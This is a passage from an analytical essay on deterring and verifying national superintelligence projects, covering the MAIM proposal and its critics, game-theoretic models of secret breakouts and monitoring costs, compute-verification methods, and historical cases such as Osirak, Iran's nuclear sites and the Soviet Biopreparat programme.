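Despite the similar name, MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction, in which each side can retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has harmed it. Most of the escalation ladder is deterrence by denial, since it aims to make the rival's AI project fail. Only the top of the ladder, which involves attacks on targets unrelated to AI, is deterrence by punishment.

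Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as both a forecast and a recommendation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney tests the forecast in a scenario where the United States leads and China threatens it. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months. If China took such action, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, but they show that a forecast can be more likely wrong than right even when each step is plausible.

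### Seeing the project and naming the line

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost far less to build than its American competitors, and senior officials in Washington said it had surprised them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) uses the episode to argue that chip and data-centre counts measure a rival's progress poorly, because better algorithms can matter as much. A state monitoring a rival also has to watch many laboratories at once and may have very little time to respond after a breakthrough. Spying also adds tension, because a spy who can see how far a project has got can probably steal from it too.

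A government with poor information can miss a real breakout, or it can attack a project that was harmless. The second mistake also weakens deterrence, because compliance no longer keeps a state safe. If the others wrongly stop a compliant state with probability f, compliance is worth −fL instead of 0, and the condition becomes

q ≥ (G + fL)/(G + L)

If G and L are both 4, a 10 percent chance of a mistaken attack raises the required q from 50 percent to 55 percent. The 50 percent in the earlier example is then too low, even though the other states are no worse at catching real defectors. More aggressive governments may raise both q and f.

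Inspections would reduce both kinds of mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, but MIRI considers this circular. A state must be able to see its rival's work before it can credibly threaten to attack if that work goes too far, yet the threat is supposed to be how it gets that access. To avoid this problem, the state would have to threaten targets it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, which looks much more like blackmail.

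Governments also need to know what would justify an attack. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, contrasts AI with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. A state can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Suppose a finished breakout would do a rival 10 units of harm, attacking the project would do the rival 6, and the project advances in 20 equal steps. Each step seems to do only 0.5 units of harm. A rival that looks ahead would compare the 6 with the full 10 and attack at some point, but its generals, voters and allies may never agree that the latest step justifies it.

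Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at his centre, replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, which the centre funds. They propose fully automated AI research as a red line, and think an attack would clearly be justified once a large fleet of AI systems is designing its successors without human help. They add that most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have said, without specifying a threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

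The comparison helps less than it seems to, because a government contemplating an attack on a power grid knows that the act is hostile, even if it doesn't know exactly what would follow, while a laboratory that lets AI do a little more of its research each month is doing ordinary business. MIRI adds that developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that a model's abilities can grow considerably after its main training. MIRI would place the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. That line would be easier to monitor and leave more time to respond, but governments would have to give up a good deal of harmless AI.

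### Whether an attack would stop the project

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state. Developers can return to an earlier version of a damaged model, and governments can rebuild. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In role-playing exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. The exercises are few, and the players were imagining weapons that nobody has used in this way.

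Sabotage can still be useful if it only delays a project. A project that needs two more years of work will take four if sabotage sets it back six months every year. That could be long enough for a rival to catch up or for diplomats to reach an agreement. But the delay would not deter a state willing to wait four years for superintelligence.

In time, AI projects may also become harder to attack. *Against racing to AGI* points out that algorithms and chips would keep improving under MAIM, and that developers may learn to spread training over many small sites. Developers would then no longer need large data centres to advance, so deterrence could slow AI for a while but probably not halt it permanently. If projects also became resistant to cyberattack, missiles would be the only threat left.

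A more basic objection is that L, the loss from being stopped rather than complying, is almost 0. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state which halts its programme loses roughly what an attack would take from it. If L is 0, G/(G + L) is 1, and any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

L is larger if the agreement lets members keep something valuable. A state with a profitable AI industry below the limit would put its data centres at risk by breaking out. With G at 4, permitted AI worth 4 would reduce the required q to 50 percent, just as the sanction did. But those data centres would also help the state break out faster, and the more the agreement permits, the less the state would have left to build.

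Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to be deterred. Such a state would have to spend heavily on defences, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions. Threats aimed at the most dangerous methods might also steer it towards safer ones. They don't believe that a state would race at all costs if it expected such a strong response. But the claim that MAIM would help even if deterrence failed is much weaker than the original claim that it would deter, because a slower and more careful defector could still win.

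MAIM also requires states to remain vulnerable on purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja advise them not to fortify their projects in ways that rivals might see as preparation for a breakout. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend the opposite in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against whatever military systems a rival's AI makes possible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would add a formal promise by both powers not to attack each other's AI.

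Mazarr is willing to make that promise because he thinks G is small. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with gains in some fields long before others, so that no state would gain absolute dominance at any single moment. States would then need little deterring, but if he is wrong, the dispersed and fortified projects he recommends would be ideal for a defector.

### The danger of carrying out the threat

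The target of an attack can threaten to retaliate, which may deter the state that was trying to deter it. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be more provocative than a cyberattack. A government would also hesitate to bomb a company for training an AI model because most people regard the training as legitimate business and would regard the bombing as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change once officials understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

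Mutual suspicion could lead to an attack that neither side wants. If each government expects the other to strike as soon as it sees a breakthrough coming, each has a reason to strike first. Mazarr argues that nuclear deterrence, by contrast, kept the peace because neither superpower could gain by attacking first when the other would still be able to retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja see this as a complaint about the race, not about their proposal. They argue that states that fear domination will consider sabotage whether or not anyone names it, and that an agreed ladder with regular talks would make it less chaotic. They are right that the temptation already exists, but that does not mean governments should organise their relations around it, since official plans and public threats can make an attack more likely as well as more orderly.

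In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare deterrence with racing and cooperation. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which joint restraint is worth 3 to each state, racing alone 4, joint racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They then lower joint racing to 1, and lower racing alone to 3 because the winner may lose control or fail to achieve dominance. They raise joint restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of deterrence and cooperation. The result is an assurance game in which a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one third likely to do the same. They warn that only the order of the payoffs is meaningful, so the one-third threshold has no special significance, and they base the changes on argument rather than measurement.

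They reject racing. They are undecided on deterrence because both deterrence and a race risk nuclear escalation, and they cannot tell which risks it more. They also worry that governments locked in a standoff would train AI systems to gain power over a rival, which could make those systems harder to control. They judge cooperation promising in nearly all circumstances and unlikely to raise the risk of war if members agree on limited inspections and penalties. But they admit that few concrete proposals exist for penalties strong enough to restrain a major power. Cooperation, their preferred option, therefore needs some of the deterrence they are unsure about.

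### What preventive attacks have achieved

Nobody is known to have bombed a data centre to prevent superintelligence, so the closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel's government believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The United Nations Security Council, including the United States, condemned the attack.

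Defenders of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when it lost the Gulf War and inspectors began to dismantle its programme. Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that French technicians and international inspectors would have made secret production difficult. After reviewing Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into enriching uranium at secret sites, and outsiders discovered the scale of the work only after the 1991 war.

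Both sides can be right, because the raid closed one route to a bomb but increased Iraq's efforts on another that was harder to detect. That result was not inevitable. Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed there in 2007.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had recently fought the other country, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policies. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that a state that feels sufficiently threatened is willing to attack despite serious consequences for itself. This supports MAIM's prediction that rivals will consider force, but it does not establish that force works, and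 many of the plans they studied never led to an attack.

In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had set Iran's nuclear programme back by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. The strikes badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium. But the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before the war, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and by the end of 2025 inspectors still could not verify where the uranium was.

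An attack can thus reduce the chance of detecting the next attempt. If the chance of detection in the opening example fell from 90 to 50 percent, q would fall to 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 28 percent. With G at 4, L would have to rise above 10 to deter another breakout. Iran's case also shows how hard it is to reassure a state that compliance will keep it safe. Inspectors had found Iran in breach of its obligations, but American intelligence had said in March of that year that Iran was not building a weapon, and Iran was negotiating with Washington when the bombing began.

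An AI programme would be harder to set back than a nuclear one in one respect, because a state can copy a trained model and store it in several places, which it cannot do with enriched uranium. An attack on the data centre would have to come before training had produced a model worth copying. A later attack would destroy the defector's computers but leave it with the model.

### Who pays for enforcement

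If one state stops a defector, all the others are safer whether they helped or not, so each would prefer that another take the risk. Suppose that stopping the defector benefits every other state by 8 and that whoever attacks loses 6. A state that knows only it can act will do so, because it gains a net 2. If two states can act, each can hope to gain the full 8 by leaving the attack to the other.

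Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If the states cannot agree on who should act, then in one equilibrium each acts with a probability that makes acting and waiting equally good for the others. With two states, each stays passive 75 percent of the time, and at least one acts in about 44 percent of cases. With five states, at least one acts in only about 30 percent. A larger coalition may be less likely to respond than a single state, and a defector that knows this will expect a lower q.

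Sanctions need many participants to work, but each has a reason to drop out, because it would keep its own trade and could take over the customers that others give up. The costs also fall unevenly. If the coalition withholds chips, American, Taiwanese, Dutch and South Korean companies bear most of the losses, while countries that make no chips lose no sales. When the European Union banned most Russian oil in 2022, it exempted oil delivered by pipeline, largely because Hungary and other landlocked members depended on it.

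States can reduce the temptation to wait for others to punish a defector by settling responsibilities in advance. An agreement could name the state that leads each response, compensate those that lose most from sanctions, and cut off members that refuse to take part. Penalties that begin automatically, unless members vote to stop them, would make waiting harder. These rules work only if governments follow them even when a defector offers them reasons not to. Some states would also have to take on the burden of punishing those that fail to punish a defector.

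### A last mover with nuclear weapons

A defector's nuclear weapons make attacking it riskier for every state. If a state counts nuclear war as a loss of 1,000, a 1 percent chance that the defector would start one adds 10 to the expected loss from attacking. The state would then not attack for a benefit of 8, even if it would otherwise have acted alone.

The calculation changes if being dominated is nearly as bad as nuclear war. Suppose the attacker would lose 800 if the breakout succeeded and has an 80 percent chance of preventing it. Attacking is worth 640, so it would accept up to a 64 percent chance of nuclear war. MAIM is credible between nuclear powers only if both see superintelligence this way and each knows that the other does. Wildeford and Delaney think that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

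Some historical cases support their doubt. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. The Soviet Union considered it in 1969, when China had only a small arsenal, and also held back. Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack, though. Ukrainian drones hit Russia's strategic bombers in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival and had much less to lose by escalating than a country at peace.

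Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that milder forms of attack are more likely, but these are also the ones a large country could most easily survive.

The weaker threats would work better against China than against the United States, the two likely last movers. If China continued alone, the United States could withhold some chips and, more importantly, resume from a position ahead of it. China would then face a race that it might lose. If the United States continued alone, it would already have the best chips, and no rival could overtake it by resuming. Sanctions would be extremely expensive for whoever imposed them, because the United States issues the world's main reserve currency. Its rivals would be left with sabotage, and the United States could respond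 to that with nuclear weapons.

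## Detecting a secret programme in time to respond

Chip embargoes, sabotage and a renewed race cannot stop a breakout that nobody has noticed, and they may not stop one noticed late. The response window runs from the start of a secret advance to the point at which a response comes too late. If a secret project needs ten months to become decisive and other states need two months to respond, they have to discover it within eight.

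### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. The great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten their security. Inspectors would also have had to examine the civilian biotechnology industry and its trade secrets, because defensive and offensive research look much alike.

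The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972. About two years later it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and other civilian products while it developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The United States said in 1980 that it suspected the truth, but it had no right to inspect the plant. The convention allowed it to complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

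Strong evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. By then Biopreparat had existed for about fifteen years. British and American leaders at first raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, did not admit that the programme had existed until 1992.

The lack of inspections also hurt the side that complied. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later emigrated, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but the United States had no accepted way to prove it.

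The West's late discovery of the Soviet biological weapons programme did it little strategic harm, because these weapons could not give the Soviet Union the decisive advantage that governments might expect from superintelligence.

### What outsiders can see

A frontier AI programme is harder to hide than a biological weapons laboratory because it needs so much equipment. When Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025, training the largest models took tens of thousands of advanced chips. Satellites can spot the data centres that hold them, and a building's size and power supply give a rough idea of how many chips are inside.

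But outsiders cannot tell from orbit whether the chips are answering customers' questions, modelling the weather or training a forbidden system. Algorithms are even less visible. A better training method may be a few pages of mathematics and, unlike CFC-11, it leaves nothing in the air for a distant station to measure. Data is easy to copy, and nobody can prove that no copy exists.

Changes in researchers' behaviour can reveal a secret project. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. A government that knows this can have its scientists keep publishing. Even a government that shows inspectors everything its declared team does would struggle to prove that it has no other team.

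Chips are the most useful thing to count because they are physical, few companies can make them, and a chip doing declared work cannot also be doing secret work. But the count has to be nearly complete. If a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors account for 95 percent of them, the missing 50,000 may be enough for a large secret training run, and even if inspectors account for 99 percent, 10,000 are still missing.

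If developers learn to spread training over many small sites, as Harack and colleagues assume in order to be cautious, inspectors will have to watch small data centres as well as large ones. A cheat could split a forbidden project into a thousand ordinary-looking jobs, but inspectors who examined a random 1 percent of all jobs would almost certainly pick at least one of the thousand. They would still have to recognise what it was, and they could not check data centres they didn't know about.

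Spies might find that data centre, but a government that learns of a violation from a spy may keep quiet to protect the source, or accuse the violator without evidence that other governments can examine. All agreements limiting nuclear weapons before 1987 relied on satellites and other means that each side operated alone. Harack and colleagues do not think such means would be enough to verify rules about what AI chips compute.

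### Which methods exist

Verification therefore has two tasks. One is to check that declared computing is what its owner claims, and the other is to make sure that no large undeclared computing exists (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). Some of the methods are much closer to use than others.

| Method | What it could reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, power data and spying | Large sites, signs of undeclared work | In use |
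| Visits by inspectors | Number of chips and how they are connected | Proven in arms control, untried in an AI treaty |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | False declarations, hidden projects | Nearly ready |
| Confidential computing | Results of agreed tests on private data | On some current chips, but unproven against a great power |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether chips behave as their owner claims | Designed in outline |
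| Neutral data centre | Whether secret computations followed the rules | Proposed |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Past use of a chip, with possible limits on future use | Proposed |

Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence need little new technology. If each had an independent 20 percent chance of exposing a secret project within a year, together they would have a 49 percent chance. But they may not be independent, because a state can weaken all three by staffing its project only with loyal people. This is harder for a project that needs thousands of people than for one that needs fifty.

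Confidential computing lets two parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that recent Nvidia chips support it. The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated how organisations can inspect code together and run it on data they keep secret from each other. Harack thinks this method could already be used for commercial models, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets because its designers did not build it to withstand the United States or China.

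For more sensitive work, Harack and colleagues propose combining cryptographic commitments with a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard. While a country's chips run, hardware would produce the commitments, which are short strings that each correspond to one exact set of data without revealing it. The country would later bring the data to the centre, where a computer would check it against the strings to detect any alteration, run the tests, and report only whether the country had obeyed the rules. The design also lets the inspecting side keep its tests secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

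The hardware that produces these strings could be part of the chip or sit in the network around it. New chip features would take years to design and years more to spread, and neither side could fully examine a finished chip without destroying it. Network devices can use older, simpler components. Harack and colleagues think companies could design and install them with perhaps only several months of concentrated work, but they list the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale among the open questions.

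Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would go further. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a small security processor that would sit beside each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. It could accurately report what the chip had done and block forbidden work. Rival powers would have to trust the processor, so they suggest that the powers design it together, or that each bloc supply its own processor and the device lock whenever their outputs conflict.

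Aarne and Petrie would also test one in every thousand finished devices at random to protect production. If a state sneaked 1,000 compromised devices into the supply, the chance of testing at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. With 10,000 it would be almost certain, and with 100 it would be less than 10 percent. This protects well against secretly training a large model, which would take many devices, but a thief might need only one compromised device to extract a model that already exists. The system would also miss small amounts of unregistered computing. Aarne and Petrie accept this because they expect the most powerful models to pose the greatest dangers, an assumption that better algorithms could undermine.

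Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that, until then, states can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Inspectors could not repeatedly examine millions of chips, but they could check a site once, seal and monitor its equipment, and return at random times. Governments would have to be willing to let them in.

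### What inspectors learn besides compliance

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why governments often refuse monitoring. It must reveal enough to reassure the other side, but what it reveals may help that side attack. Sometimes any monitoring thorough enough to reassure would also create this risk, so rivals keep arming even though both would prefer an agreement. Their cases include the Cold War and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what inspections revealed about his security services against him.

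The danger of disclosing locations is especially clear for AI if rivals also rely on threats to attack each other's projects, because an air force or hackers could use the inspectors' list of data centres to choose targets. Scattering and hiding the chips would protect them, but it would also help a state cheat on the agreement. Harack and colleagues suggest putting chips in sealed, monitored containers that inspectors check before the owner moves them to an undisclosed place, though nobody has yet shown that this would work.

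In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so entangled that monitoring would intrude on both military and economic secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by using separate hardware. That might help to control weapons, but it would do less to stop superintelligence, which a company could build as a civilian product.

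Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about inspections. A person walking through a data centre sees racks and cables, not the models running there. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to missile sites, which were much more sensitive than data centres. Governments could also keep military equipment away from AI data centres so that inspectors have less to see. This reasoning is convincing for commercial data centres but weaker for military or intelligence ones, where even the location may be secret.

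### How much monitoring deters a breakout

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much monitoring a pause would need and whether states would pay for it. Its purpose is to test Plan A, a proposed American-Chinese agreement that includes a five-year pause. In the model, a leader and a follower agree to stop improving AI while they continue safety research, but either can secretly keep improving its AI.

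The payoffs below are illustrative. Gan says no evidence guides the values that he puts on survival and control. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

In a simple two-country model, survival is worth 1 to each country, and sole control over what follows is worth another 4. If both pause or both advance, each expects half of that control, so surviving is worth 3 in total. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 if both advance. If only one advances, it gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 and its rival gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. Without monitoring,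 this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that monitors discover a secret advance at an average rate of m findings a month, and that the response window is t months. They find it in time with probability 1 − exp(−mt). The other country then resumes its own programme, because racing brings it 1.0 and waiting only 0.6, and the defector also gets 1.0. A secret advance is therefore worth

3.2 × exp(−mt) + 1.0 × [1 − exp(−mt)] = 1 + 2.2 × exp(−mt)

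Compliance is worth 2.5, so the advance does not pay when

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/t, or about 0.383/t

With a 12-month window, monitoring has to produce at least 0.032 findings a month. At that minimum rate, a secret project would run for 31 months on average before anyone found it.

m must be large enough to deter a secret programme but small enough that countries still agree to join. Each country pays 27m in advance for monitoring and joins only if the agreement is still worth at least as much as racing. This requires 2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Deterrence requires an m of only 0.032, so an agreement is possible.

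One defector from the Soviet programme in about fifteen years amounts to roughly 0.006 findings a month, less than a fifth of the rate Gan's example requires. At that rate, the chance of discovering a programme within 12 months is about 6 percent. One case cannot establish a reliable rate, and the outbreak at Sverdlovsk was an earlier clue, but the gap between the two rates is large.

### A deterred breakout would usually succeed

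At 0.032 findings a month, monitors would have only a 32 percent chance of catching a defector in time, so a breakout would succeed 68 percent of the time. It would still not be worth trying, because success would leave the defector only 0.7 better off than compliance, while failure would leave it 1.5 worse off. Under the deterrence rule from the previous section, q ≥ G/(G + L), the chance of timely detection must be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent.

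This should worry a government that doubts its rival makes such calculations. To reduce a breakout's chance of success to 10 percent, monitoring would have to produce 0.19 findings a month. That would cost each country about 5.2, more than twice what the joint pause is worth. In this example, countries would willingly pay for enough monitoring to make cheating a bad bet, but even at the ceiling of 0.056 findings a month, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed 51 percent of the time.

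Monitoring turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which mutual racing also remains an equilibrium after both countries have signed and paid. A country that expects its rival to cheat gets a payoff of 1.0 by cheating too. If it complies, it gets 1.0 when monitors catch the rival in time and 0.6 when they do not, so complying is worse on average.

The more countries spend on monitoring, the less confident each has to be that the other will comply. At the cheapest level that deters, a country that is certain its rival will comply is only just willing to comply itself. At the spending ceiling, it needs to be about 36 percent sure. The cheapest level is therefore fragile, although Gan shows that both countries prefer it to the other levels that can support cooperation.

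### Why the window shrinks

Gan's follower starts six months behind, but would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. About 81 percent of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, the close following that ChinaTalk calls drafting. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to copy and must rely more on its own slower research. In a simplified version with constant research speeds, if copying initially contributes u times as much as the follower's own research, the time to catch up is the original lead multiplied by

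(1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

When u is 3.9, this is about 2, so a six-month lead gives about 12 months. A follower that copied nothing would catch up in six months.

During the pause, both countries' AI stays at the same level, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so a project that starts a year into the pause can do research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. The follower then needs less time to catch up, even though the visible gap is the same.

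| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The lower bound meets the ceiling when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan's follower reaches this window at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but it would cost each country more than the country gains from the pause. At month 24, the agreement is worth 0.70, compared with 1.0 for racing.

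An agreement that also froze the stock of chips would remove this source of time pressure, but Gan treats the growth of computing power as given. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the last workable date would fall to month 10.9. Slow decisions also make the date earlier. If a country needs one month to resume its programme after a finding, the date falls from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needs two, to month 10.9.

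The more closely matched the rivals are, the less time they have to respond to a secret programme. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and copied nothing, it could close the six-month gap in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's baseline cost, no agreement between them could begin. If the two were also equally capable, a secret advance would put the cheat ahead at once, so a pause could work only if a short lead was not decisive. The pause would hold until month 12.4 if a breakout had to cover the ground that an unrestrained programme covers in 12 months, but it could not start if the breakout had to cover only six months' ground.

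### Buying more time

Cheaper monitoring makes the largest difference. Halving the cost of monitoring raises the ceiling to 0.111 findings a month and lowers the critical window to 3.45 months. Cooperation then lasts until month 31.8. After that, too little of the assumed 36-month pause remains for the follower to catch up before the leader resumes. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the first day. Research on verification before any treaty exists could therefore determine whether a treaty is possible, including between rivals with equal computing power.

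The countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors check it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the overall chance of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. He applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the payoff example, which lowers it to 6.8 percent and raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. A breakout becomes less tempting, and both countries will pay more for monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. The gain disappears if the extra checking adds more than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

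Gan counts only the money and other resources spent on monitoring, not the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe. At the start of the pause, once monitoring is paid for, the agreement is worth about 0.64 more to each country than racing. A country would refuse to sign if opening its data centres reduced its security by more than that. Halving the price of inspections might not help, because cheaper inspections can reveal just as much.

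### Whether overtaking for a time is decisive

The date of 18.9 months depends on what governments want as well as on how fast AI advances. Gan's broader scenario is much more dangerous than the payoff example, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. At that risk, the leader would rather wait than answer a breakout, so its threat to resume is not credible and monitoring cannot deter a breakout. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation becomes possible then and lasts only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost immediately.

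Gan also doubts that the follower's breakout would be decisive. The model treats the follower as having won once it overtakes the leader's frozen AI. But the follower then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same level and date. Even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts, at month 39.6. Gan's numbers therefore apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to attack. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat than the model's payoffs imply.

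The leader's own secret advance may be the greater danger, since the leader is already ahead and does faster research. In the main example, Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to such an advance, without deriving that figure. If the response time also shrinks as computing power grows, and 12 months of unrestrained progress is enough for a decisive lead, cooperation ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

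## How nuclear non-proliferation dealt with late entrants

Nuclear weapons, like AI, seemed to promise dominance to the first state that built them. Governments could not stop the second state from building them, but they did much better with the states that came later. For eighty years they have tried to keep the weapons from spreading, an effort known as non-proliferation, by combining shared fears, reputation, threats and inspections. The results have varied widely between different kinds of state.

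### The offer of 1946

In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the American envoy Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. It would inspect all countries, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only nuclear power, would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the system of control was working.

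The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which the United States would destroy its bombs first and the two sides would settle the controls later. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb the previous August. Under Baruch's plan, he would have had to end it and admit inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to make more. Most UN members also sided with the United States, so the Soviet Union expected to be outvoted in the new authority.

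Suppose that the Soviet Union valued a world without nuclear weapons at 7, matching the Americans by building its own bomb at 5, and a lasting American monopoly at 1. If it thought the United States would keep its side of the bargain with probability s, accepting was worth 7s + (1 − s), or 1 + 6s. That is more than 5 only if s is above two thirds, and Stalin's trust in Washington was surely lower. The Americans had the same difficulty with the Soviet version of the bargain. Both governments could therefore sincerely prefer a world without nuclear weapons and still refuse to take the first risk.

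Historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan, and some doubt that Baruch meant his to succeed. Soviet spies had already obtained the design of an American bomb, so Moscow could expect to catch up within a few years, and a state that close behind has little reason to accept a freeze. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### From four nuclear powers to nine

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that ten might have them by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists nine today: Russia, the United States, France, Britain, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. It cites an estimate of 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90 percent of them Russian or American.

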